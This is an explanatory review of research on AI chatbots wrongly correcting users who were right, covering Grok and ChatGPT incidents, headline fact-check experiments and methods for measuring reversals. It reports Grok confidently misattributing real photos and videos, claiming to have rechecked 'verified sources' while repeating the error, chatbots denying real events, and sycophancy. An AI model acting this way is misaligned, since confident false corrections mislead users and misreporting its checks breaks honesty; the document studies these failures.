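# Persuasive AI corrections that are themselves mistaken

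## What a mistaken AI correction is

When people use chatbots to check claims, settle arguments or get advice, the reply often disputes what they believed. A correction is a statement by an AI system that something the user believes or says is wrong. A correction is mistaken if the user was right.

The harm from mistaken corrections depends on how often AI systems make them and how persuasive they are. A message's persuasiveness is how far it moves people's beliefs or answers toward the position it supports. A false correction wastes the user's time even if it convinces nobody, and if the user believes it, they end up worse informed than before the conversation.

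Interest in the problem has grown out of research on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work linking sycophancy to the spread of misinformation and the reinforcement of harmful norms. An obvious remedy is more pushback, meaning any reply in which an AI system disputes a user's claim, premise or instruction, but a system that disputes more false claims may also dispute more true ones.

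### Incidents with deployed chatbots

In early August 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, where a photograph of an emaciated girl came from. Grok answered that it was taken in Yemen in October 2018 and showed seven-year-old Amal Hussain. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, reported for the news agency AFP that the photograph actually shows nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City, and that AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa took it on 2 August 2025. When users challenged the answer, Grok replied that it relied on "verified sources". A later reply acknowledged the error, but the next day Grok again answered that the photograph was from Yemen. AFP also tried Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI that is trained partly on AFP articles, and got the same wrong country.

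DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced two more photographs of hungry children in Gaza, both from the Associated Press, which Grok had wrongly placed in Iraq in 2014 and in Yemen in 2016. Users repeated Grok's claims under the original posts, one of which was by the US senator Bernie Sanders. Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, was accused of spreading disinformation for posting the photograph of Mariam Dawwas.

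These reports show that the chatbot made the error and that people repeated it, but not that anyone gave up a true belief. Some of the users who repeated the Yemen story may have doubted the photographs before they saw Grok's reply, and nobody recorded what they thought at that point. It is also unclear who was being corrected, because a person who asks where a picture comes from may have no belief about it yet. In these cases, the person with the right belief was often the one who had posted the picture.

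Chatbots have also denied events that had just happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) discusses a test by the magazine Wired, which asked several chatbots about the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro within hours of the raid. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, rejected the premise of the question and added that such sensational claims probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

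Wired attributed the error to the training cutoff, the date after which a model has no new training data. For the version of ChatGPT tested, that date was September 2024. CJR disputes this, with good reason. Two days after the raid, staff at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model over a weekend. The software that decides when a question needs a web search is more likely to be at fault. A model's error rate when it answers from training data alone is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy with search switched on, though search helps only when the system uses it.

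An AI sometimes repeats a mistaken correction even after being directly challenged. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* (2026) describes a real video of fires in Tehran that Grok attributed to a 2017 wildfire in California. Users supplied footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told the chatbot to revise its answer. In its next reply, Grok claimed to have rechecked the sources and still said the video was from California.

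### Who was right, and what changed

The chatbot Grok made two different errors about a fire in Glasgow in March 2026, according to *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. An X account posted a video of the fire with a caption saying it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack, and Grok confirmed the caption. When another user asked whether a photograph of the fire was real, Grok repeatedly insisted that it was AI-generated, although it was real. The second error was a mistaken correction of anyone who had believed the photograph, whereas in the first Grok endorsed a false claim.

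The table sorts such cases by whether the user and the AI system are right before the user reacts.

| User beforehand | AI system | What the AI system has done | Change to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmed a true belief | Usually none |
| Right | Wrong | Made a mistaken correction | Harmful reversal: the user moves from a right answer to a wrong one |
| Wrong | Right | Made a sound correction | Helpful reversal: the user moves from a wrong answer to a right one |
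| Wrong | Wrong | Confirmed the false belief, or put forward a different falsehood | The user stays wrong, or exchanges one wrong answer for another |

The last row also includes a fifth outcome, in which one wrong belief replaces another. For example, RTÉ reports that Grok later described the Glasgow video as a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. That answer rightly implied that the video did not show a missile attack in March 2026, but it gave the wrong city and year. A user who had believed the caption and then accepted this answer would still have been wrong about where and when the video was filmed.

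An AI system can replace a user's wrong answer with another wrong answer only if the question has at least three possible answers. If the user and the AI system disagree on a true-or-false question, exactly one of them is right, so the AI system is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong user. When a question has more possible answers, a researcher who counts only changes of answer would mistake a change from one wrong answer to another for progress.

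Common classification schemes do not clearly separate mistaken corrections from other errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. They sort the possible results into eight combinations, by whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision are each right or wrong. The combination "wrong, wrong, wrong" includes both people who kept their original wrong answer and people who switched to a different wrong answer. Researchers also disagree about when this combination counts as over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person who was already wrong and agrees with wrong advice is over-relying, just like a person who abandoned a right answer. A newer view, which ten of the 22 experiments apply, counts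 only cases where the advice conflicted with the initial decision. The newer view fits mistaken corrections better, since a person who was already wrong had no true belief to lose.

Vennemeyer and colleagues classify the model's reply instead of the user's final answer. If *c* is the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the truth, the model agrees when *y = c* and is correct when *y = y\**. They call agreement genuine when the user's claim is right and sycophantic when it is wrong, as when a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5. Disagreement is likewise either correct or incorrect. If the user says 6 and the model answers 5, the incorrect disagreement is a mistaken correction. If the user says 5 and the model answers 4, the reply is also an incorrect disagreement, but the user was already wrong. To count only mistaken corrections, a researcher must also require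 that the user's claim was true, *c = y\**.

Identifying a reversal also requires a record of what the person thought first. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis used, at least in part, a two-step procedure in which participants decide alone, see the advice and may then revise their answer. If the advice is on the screen from the beginning, researchers can't tell whether a person who answers wrongly would have been right without it.

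### Three sources of error

Grok's error about the Gaza photograph was an unintended model error, meaning that no one at xAI had asked for it. These are the errors ordinary users encounter, so they are the best evidence of how often deployed systems go wrong and on which subjects. But they are awkward to use in experiments, because researchers don't choose where the model fails, and the items it gets wrong may be obscure or ambiguous ones that people are also unsure about. If participants follow wrong corrections more readily than right ones, this may be because those items are harder.

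Experimenters can get round this by planting the error. They randomly give some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same item, so that only the correctness of the advice differs. This makes the experiment less realistic. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, seven of which simulated the AI system, and warn that people may behave differently with a real one. A falsehood written by a researcher may be easier or harder to spot than one a model generates by accident. Researchers also choose how often errors appear. Participants who catch several in a row may start to discount later advice, which would make errors look less dangerous than they are in a generally reliable product, where they are rare.

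In a third kind of experiment, researchers instruct a model to argue for a falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, participants first answered 30 survey questions, averaging 49% accuracy, and then discussed some of them with assistants that had an assigned answer to defend. The conversations averaged 1.2 minutes and about six messages. For the final round, the researchers picked questions on which participants had little confidence, 21% on average. After the conversations, confidence rose to 76%, but accuracy on the same questions was 47%, compared with 50% beforehand, a balance that the researchers had built in.

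That result is worrying, but people had little conviction about those questions to begin with, so it doesn't show how many would have given up an answer they felt sure of. The instruction to defend a wrong answer also matters. A model following it can spend the whole conversation making the best case for that answer, while a chatbot that errs by accident may hedge or back down when the user objects, as Grok briefly did over the Gaza photograph. But accidental errors could also be more persuasive, because they tend to occur where the truth is hard to look up, such as in breaking news, and users then have little evidence to check a confident reply against.

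A rate measured in one kind of experiment can't be applied to another. A model's success at arguing for assigned falsehoods indicates what it could do for someone who wants to mislead people, but not how often it misleads people unprompted. Counting a model's accidental errors doesn't show whether people believe them.

### What an experiment has to measure

Many studies of persuasion report a compliance rate, the share of answers that match what the persuader argued for. This rate is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether participants can tell good advice from bad. If 70% of participants give the assistant's answer when it is right and 70% give it when it is wrong, they are not telling the two apart, but the compliance rate is still 70%. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to the agreement fraction, a similar measure that eight of their 22 studies used. The compliance rate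 can also include participants who already held the persuader's answer and so were not persuaded.

Some people change their answers when simply asked twice, because they guessed the first time or have thought again. This is one reason to include a control group, whose participants answer the same questions without the AI's message. Suppose 10% of right answers turn wrong in the control group and 25% turn wrong after a mistaken correction. The correction then accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people with and without AI advice and found that those with advice were less willing to admit they did not know the answer, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. Wrong advice can therefore do harm without changing a right answer, by leading people who would have said "I don't know" to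 answer wrongly. A study without a control group would have missed this effect.

An experiment also needs both true and false items. The usual measure that combines them is discernment, the share of true items people believe minus the share of false items they believe. Suppose participants believe 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, so their discernment is 30 points. They then consult a fact checker that labels every headline false, and their belief in both kinds drops by 20 points. If the study had used only false headlines, the fact checker would seem to have worked, because belief in them fell from 30% to 10%. But belief in true headlines also fell, from 60% to 40%, so discernment is still 30 points.

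Tests of AI systems can also miss mistaken corrections. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about circulating claims just before it published its own verdicts. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. In most of the examples it describes, a chatbot said that something fake was real. But the trial drew on false claims that Full Fact was about to debunk, so the chatbots had few chances to dispute a true one. To find mistaken corrections, a tester has to present true claims and measure the false challenge rate, which is the share of users' correct claims that the AI system disputes.

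A low sycophancy score is no substitute for that figure, because a model can become worse at accepting true claims without becoming less sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues showed this by altering the internal activations of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an openly available model, along a direction associated with genuine agreement. The model then agreed less often with right claims, while its agreement with wrong claims hardly changed. The experiment used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and no developer would train a product this way.

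*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) applied the precaution to similar interventions, meant to make a Qwen model less agreeable. Its test included eight true claims as well as eight false ones, because a model that contradicted everything would have scored perfectly on the false claims alone. Two interventions, which had the model act as a sceptic or a judge, left the right answer in place on all 16 claims. A third, the devil's advocate, left three cases unresolved. Sixteen claims are enough to catch a model that disputes everything, but too few to estimate a false challenge rate with any precision.

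## ChatGPT fact checks that labelled true headlines false

In March 2023, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues at Indiana University showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants ChatGPT's opinion on each one. They report in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024) that ChatGPT called four of the true headlines false, and that people who saw those verdicts believed the headlines less.

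### Design of the experiment

The 2,159 participants resembled the US population in gender, age, race, education and party. The 1,049 people in the belief group answered a yes-or-no question about whether they believed each headline was accurate. The 1,110 in the sharing group answered whether they would share it on social media. The researchers put the two questions to separate groups because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

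They then assigned the members of each group to one of four conditions:

- **Control:** the headlines alone.
- **Forced AI check:** ChatGPT's assessment under every headline.
- **Optional AI check:** a button that revealed the same assessment.
- **Human check:** an assessment written by a person under every headline.

The researchers generated the AI fact checks with ChatGPT 3.5, using the same prompt for every headline. In it, a user says they saw the claim that day and asks whether it is likely to be true. Three of the researchers independently labelled each answer "true", "false" or "unsure", and they used the majority label.

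| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It was right about 21 of the 40 headlines, one more than if it had labelled them all false.

*Beyond AI advice*, a later reanalysis of the data, puts the model's accuracy at 52% because it counts "unsure" as a wrong answer. That is harsh, since an unsure answer is better than a false one. Leaving out the unsure answers, ChatGPT was right in 21 of 25 cases, but four of its seven definite verdicts on true headlines were still wrong. Its false challenge rate across all 20 true headlines was 20%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42% because there were so few headlines.

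The false headlines were older than the true ones, so they may have been more likely to appear in ChatGPT's training data. For many of the true headlines, ChatGPT replied that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. The researchers tried prompts that forced a choice between true and false, but these did not improve overall accuracy.

### Effects on belief and sharing

In the belief group, discernment, the main preregistered outcome, was 4.5 points lower with forced AI checks than in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −10.04 to +0.90 points). This is weak evidence that the checks were harmless, because the interval includes losses of up to ten points but gains of less than one. With optional checks, the difference was −0.27 points. Sharing discernment also differed little from the control group, by −0.43 points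 with forced checks and −0.67 with optional ones.

Human fact checks raised belief discernment by 18.06 points and sharing discernment by 8.98. Most of the gain in belief discernment came from a 15.63-point rise in belief in true headlines, while belief in false headlines changed little. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it seldom helped readers in this way.

These results do not show that people trust human fact checkers more than AI, because the two kinds of check differed in accuracy and style as well as in origin. The human checks gave the right verdict on every headline, stated it plainly at the start and commented on the publisher's reputation. Participants in the human condition did not know who had written the checks. The researchers added that condition at the request of reviewers and collected its data between March and June 2024, a year after the control group's.

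To find out why the AI checks had failed, DeVerna and colleagues compared the forced and control conditions separately for each combination of headline and verdict. This analysis was exploratory: it was not part of the plan they had registered, so its results need confirmation more than the main ones do. Two changes stood out in the belief group:

- Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points (95% confidence interval −18.67 to −6.89).
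- Belief in the two false headlines about which ChatGPT was unsure rose by 9.12 points (1.69 to 16.35).

The first result is more secure because its interval lies well away from zero. The second is based on two headlines, but it suggests that "unsure" may not be a safe answer. In the sharing group, willingness to share rose by 11.09 points for the three true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed and by 9.77 points for the two false headlines on which its answer was unsure.

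All participants saw the same 40 headlines, so the effect of these errors on the overall result can be calculated. Belief fell by 12.75 points on four of the 20 true headlines, which lowers average belief in true headlines by 2.55 points. Belief rose by 9.12 points on two of the 20 false headlines, which raises average belief in false headlines by 0.91 points. Together, these changes lower discernment by 3.46 points, about three quarters of the 4.5-point fall. The 18 correct "false" verdicts did not make up for this.

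The fall of 12.75 points is a net difference between groups, not a rate of harmful reversals, because participants judged each headline only once, with the fact check already displayed.

### People who asked to see the check

In the optional condition, participants in the belief group opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 checks. But across the belief and sharing groups, about half opened nearly all the checks, and the rest opened only a handful.

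In their second exploratory analysis, the researchers compared belief in headlines whose checks people had opened with belief in those whose checks they had left closed. For true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, belief was 16.59 points lower when people had opened the check, which is consistent with the result from the forced condition. But for false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, belief was 29.35 points higher when people had opened the check.

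Participants chose which fact checks to read, so those who looked may have differed from the others before they saw anything. They may have opened checks on headlines they already found believable, perhaps hoping for confirmation, and then ignored verdicts they disliked. This explanation is more likely than that telling people a headline is false makes them believe it. Only the comparison between the whole optional group and the control group relies on random assignment, and it showed almost no change in discernment.

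### Four headlines and one old model

The evidence on mistaken corrections in this experiment comes from four headlines. Comparing the forced group with a control group that saw the same four accounts for the possibility that the headlines were simply hard to believe. But the comparison can't show that people would react the same way to other mislabelled headlines, even with more participants. ChatGPT didn't call any false headline true, so the experiment can't compare mistaken corrections with mistaken endorsements. The checks also gave reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of the verdict.

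The accuracy figures are for ChatGPT in early 2023, answering a single prompt without web search. The finding about how people responded to its errors is more useful for current systems.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments in which participants questioned GPT-5.1, which could search the web, about recent political headlines. One version of the chatbot relied on left-leaning news sites and another on right-leaning ones. Depending on the experiment, the left-leaning version correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right-leaning version 80% to 86%. ChatGPT 3.5 had correctly labelled 15%.

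That is a large improvement, though the task suited the chatbots. Their instructions were to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. All the false headlines and 38% of the true ones came from articles by fact-checkers, so a search could often find a published verdict. Accuracy may well be lower on claims that no one has checked yet.

Newer models without search still sometimes label real news fake. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models the text of genuine articles and asked whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 called 12.1% of the hard news and 20.9% of the entertainment news fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 7.4% and 17.5% fake, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely made this mistake. These rates are not directly comparable with ChatGPT 3.5's four in 20, because Lai's models read whole articles and could not answer "unsure".

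Some of the errors came from treating hard-to-verify claims as false. Lai sampled 85 mistaken verdicts on entertainment stories and found that the models often objected that claims about a celebrity's private life could not be confirmed. The verdicts also depended on the prompt. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was an entertainment-news fact-checker corrected 77 of 155 errors, but in a small pilot the same instruction corrected only three of GPT-5.2's 33 errors and introduced seven new ones. Testing a model with a single prompt, as in the ChatGPT experiment, can therefore give misleading results.

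Models can misjudge true news even when they have access to evidence. Fontana, Corso and colleagues tested openly available models in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025). When the larger models had a relevant fact-checking article to read, they judged false news accurately but did much worse on true news.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by the team behind the ChatGPT experiment, tested how accurately 15 models could reproduce the ratings of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, which uses six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight. Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini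 models, which seldom cited any sources.

The best score, 0.90, came when the researchers gave GPT-4o summaries of PolitiFact articles. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and the search system nearly always found the right article, so the model could often copy the answer. The result shows that a good archive helps, but it is little evidence of how a model would judge a new claim. A six-label score also penalises confusing "true" with "mostly true", so it can't be converted into a false challenge rate.

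### Whether people still follow the errors

Participants in the GPT-5.1 experiments rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, talked to a chatbot about the headline, and then rated their trust again. The first study had 412 participants, who used both chatbots, and the second had 293, who each chose one. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
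|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When ChatGPT labelled a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when ChatGPT correctly labelled it true. People were less willing to follow ChatGPT when it labelled a false headline true. Mistaken corrections may therefore be more persuasive than mistaken endorsements, although trust in true headlines started higher and had more room to fall.

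The experiments had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, but rating them again would be unlikely on its own to raise trust after one verdict and lower it after the other. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.1 made the errors itself and researchers did not plant them, so the headlines it got wrong may have been unusually doubtful.

A fact checker can improve discernment overall and still reduce trust in the true headlines it labels false. Suppose a chatbot labels 90 of 100 true headlines true and ten false, and trust changes by the averages from the first study. Average trust in the 100 headlines would rise by about 0.74 points, but trust in the ten mislabelled ones would fall by 0.96.

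He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped people when ChatGPT had not: the chatbots had web search and fact-checking instructions, the headlines were recent, and participants could ask questions instead of reading a fixed reply. An "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines in both GPT-5.1 experiments, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had made people more likely to believe them. For true headlines, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in one GPT-5.1 experiment and slightly raised it in the other.

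### Grok and Perplexity on X

On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. At least one chatbot must have been wrong in each of those cases, but the figure doesn't show how often the error was calling a true post false.

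Professional fact-checkers are an imperfect benchmark for the chatbots. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies matched the professionals' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Many posts on X are evidently harder to classify than headlines researchers selected as clearly true or false.

ChatGPT 3.5 withheld judgement on most true claims, but Grok does not. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected requests to Grok from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a definite verdict, it called 51.4% of the posts true. They then had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts, and it disagreed with 36 of the 178 "false" verdicts it could assess. Perplexity can be wrong too, so those 36 verdicts are only possible mistakes.

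When Grok calls a true post false, volunteers can't publicly contradict it through Community Notes, X's other checking system, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had asked Grok about, and none could appear under the posts.

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. On average, the chatbots' fact checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact checks did in other studies. When participants knew which chatbot they were reading, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. In the GPT-5.1 experiments, by contrast, a chatbot's perceived politics had little effect on how much people followed it.

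## People who had the right answer and gave it up after AI advice

In an answer-first experiment, people commit to an answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again, so researchers can count harmful reversals. In an advice-first experiment, people answer only once, after they have seen the advice or had the chance to ask for it. The ChatGPT headline experiment was advice-first, so researchers could not count these reversals.

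### What an advice-first experiment can show

An experiment that shows people advice before they answer still supports an inference about lost answers if it has a control group. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer a question correctly without help, and 45 of another 100 do so after seeing wrong advice. If people were randomly assigned to the two groups, the advice lowered the number of right answers by about 15. This is a net figure, so it could mean that 15 people lost a right answer and nobody gained one, or that 25 lost one and ten gained one.

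Let *p₀* be the share of people who are right without advice and *p₁* the share who are right with it. Let *L* be the share who would have been right without the advice but are wrong with it, and *G* the share for whom the opposite holds. Then

*p₀ − p₁ = L − G*

*G* cannot be negative, so *L* is at least *p₀ − p₁*. The difference between the groups is therefore a minimum estimate of how many right answers people lost because of the advice.

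Someone who reads the AI's advice first may never work out the right answer they would otherwise have reached, so they lose it without changing their mind. A chatbot that withheld its answer until the user had tried the question might help such people, but it wouldn't stop anyone from abandoning an answer they already had.

Answer-first experiments record the reversal itself, but they are less like ordinary use because people rarely write down an answer before they consult a chatbot. Writing one first may make people think harder or become attached to it, and either effect would make the experiment understate how often people accept wrong advice outside it.

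### Two measures of reliance

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues described appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. They split this ability into two rates, both of which require people to record an answer before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis use Schemmer and colleagues' definition in their review of 22 experiments.

| Measure | Cases in the denominator | Cases in the numerator | Example |
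|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on right advice | First answer wrong, advice right | Those in which the person adopts the advice | 30/40 = 75% |
| Self-reliance | First answer right, advice wrong | Those in which the person keeps the right answer | 16/20 = 80% |

In the second example, four of the 20 people gave up a right answer, so the harmful reversal rate after a mistaken correction is 20%. Neither measure is much use alone, because a person who adopts every suggestion scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while a person who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

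The choice of denominator can greatly change the result. Suppose the same people also gave 80 right answers that the AI agreed with, and kept them all. Dividing the four reversals by all 100 right first answers, instead of by the 20 that the AI disputed, gives 4% rather than 20%, even though people are no better at resisting wrong advice.

### Quiz teams that answered before seeing the AI's answer

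The best recent evidence from people who answered before seeing AI advice comes from two quiz tournaments, reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-three experienced players of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. Entrants in an open competition had built these systems from models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, so the results concern models from 2024 and early 2025.

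On the relevant questions, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI's answer, stated confidence and explanation, and gave a final answer, the only one that scored. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI then proposed carbon with 93% confidence, the other proposed nitrogen with 87%, and the team kept its answer.

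Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in about 11 (1.7%) of the 666 cases in which they had started out right. Overall, AI advice raised the share of right answers from 42.8% to 81.7%.

But in 604 of those 666 cases, at least one AI had given the same right answer as the team. In the other 62, neither AI gave the right answer, and teams abandoned it in eight of them (12.9%). Schemmer and colleagues' definition calls for using only these 62 cases, which gives a self-reliance of 87%. The sample is small, so a 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate runs from about 7% to 23%, even if the cases are treated as independent. The 1.7% figure describes how much damage the AI teammates did in the tournament as a whole, but the 12.9% figure is the better guide to what happens when a person who is right gets only wrong advice.

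The paper's main text also states that the rate rises above 10% when both AIs agree on a wrong answer, but the appendix does not support this. It reports no harmful reversals in the 421 cases in which a team started out right and the two AIs agreed with each other, so all 11 occurred when the AIs disagreed. Likewise, a separate breakdown of revised answers shows that whenever a team switched to an answer both AIs had given, that answer was right. The figure above 10% may instead refer to the 62 cases in which neither AI supported the team's answer.

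Agreement between AIs may still be harmful. In most of the 421 cases the AIs had agreed on the right answer, and the appendix doesn't give the number in which they had agreed on a wrong one, which is at most 62 and may be far fewer. The counts also need some caution, because the appendix lists 666 cases with a right first answer and 998 with a wrong one, 1,664 in total, while the paper elsewhere gives the number of decisions as 1,440.

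AIs did more harm by agreeing with mistaken teams than by contradicting correct ones. In 31 cases, a team started with a wrong answer, one AI confirmed it and the other offered the right one. Teams failed to take the right answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), nearly twice the number of harmful reversals, where a team gave up a right answer for a wrong one, in the whole tournament.

The tournaments had no control group that discussed each question a second time without AI, so in some of the 11 cases the team might have given up the right answer anyway.

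### Wrong advice before people have answered

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments comparing people who saw AI advice before answering with a control group that had no AI. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, because a model trained mostly on online text was likely to invent them. Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, got almost all the questions wrong.

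In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. Without payment for accuracy, participants declined 35% of questions without AI and 1% with it.

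Much of the change therefore came from people replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer, which isn't a reversal because they had no right answer to lose. The accuracy figures are a more direct measure of lost answers. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. By the reasoning above, the advice led them to lose right answers on at least 18.3% of questions, or two thirds of those they would otherwise have answered correctly. The researchers conclude that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached, and the design can't separate the two.

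Participants with AI were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it when participants were not paid for accuracy. Someone who is fairly confident in a wrong answer has less reason to keep looking than someone who declined to answer.

The questions were especially hard for Step 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly when the researchers tried them, though all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The experiments tested how people treat a wrong answer and did not estimate how often current models produce one.

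### Why a control group matters

A control group also shows how many people would have been wrong on the same items without AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 labeled the items, and the researchers chose them so that four of every 20 labels were wrong. Each participant judged some items with no label and others with the label shown from the start.

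On the items that GPT-4 had mislabelled, tutors were wrong 51.6% of the time without seeing its label and 66.0% of the time with it. Online participants were wrong 53.6% of the time without the label and 75.5% with it. The label accounts for a rise of about 14 percentage points among the tutors and 22 among the online participants. The remaining errors can't be attributed to the label, since more than half of the judgements in each group were wrong without it.

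The same problem affects a figure from a study of used-car prices. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people in Germany and Austria used-car listings with GPT-5.1's verdict on whether the price was reasonable or too high. Participants followed the verdict in about 61% of the trials where it was wrong and 72% of those where it was right. The 61% is a share of trials, so it does not mean that 61% of people adopted wrong advice.

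Participants saw the AI's verdict before they answered, and nobody judged the listings without it, so the figure also doesn't measure harmful reversals. With only two possible verdicts, a person who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have matched its wrong advice half the time. It is more informative that participants were only 11 points more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong, so they were poor at telling its good verdicts from its bad ones.

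Even a study with a control group can fail to show how many people gave up a right answer after AI advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took difficult questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people the model's two most likely answers before they responded. These people's accuracy was 17.4 points higher than that of people without this help on questions the model had answered correctly. It was 5.3 points higher on questions the model had got wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

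Xu and colleagues interpret the gap as over-reliance. The result shows that the suggestions helped little when the model was wrong, but it doesn't show that they made people do worse, because average accuracy did not fall. Few people may have given up a right answer, or some may have done so while others found the right one in the model's second suggestion. In the equation above, a large *L* and a slightly larger *G* would produce the same small gain as a small *G* and no losses.

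### Why the rates differ so much

The figures range from 1.7% to 61% partly because the studies counted different things. The next table puts them on a more comparable scale. It shows the share of right answers that people lost when the AI was wrong, out of all the right answers they gave or would have given without AI. Only the figure for quiz teams comes from observed changes of answer. The others are minimum estimates calculated from group averages.

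| Experiment | Right without AI, or before it | Right after wrong advice | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz teams, neither AI backing them | 62 cases | 54 cases | 13% |
| Trained tutors, label only | 48.4% | 34.0% | At least 30% |
| Online participants, label only | 46.4% | 24.5% | At least 47% |
| Film questions, accuracy unpaid | 27.5% | 9.2% | At least 67% |
| Film questions, accuracy paid | 27% to 33% | 14% to 17% | At least 41% to 48% |

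The table omits the used-car study because it has no figure for the second column. The remaining differences are large. The experiments differed in several ways, and only some of those factors were randomized within a single experiment.

**Payment for accuracy** has the clearest evidence behind it. In three of the film experiments, the researchers randomly chose some participants to earn ten cents for each right answer, lose ten cents for each wrong one and receive nothing for declining to answer. Among people with AI advice, this raised accuracy from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. In the two experiments where participants could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake asked for advice less often. But accuracy also rose in the experiment that displayed the advice automatically, so people must also have overridden it more often.

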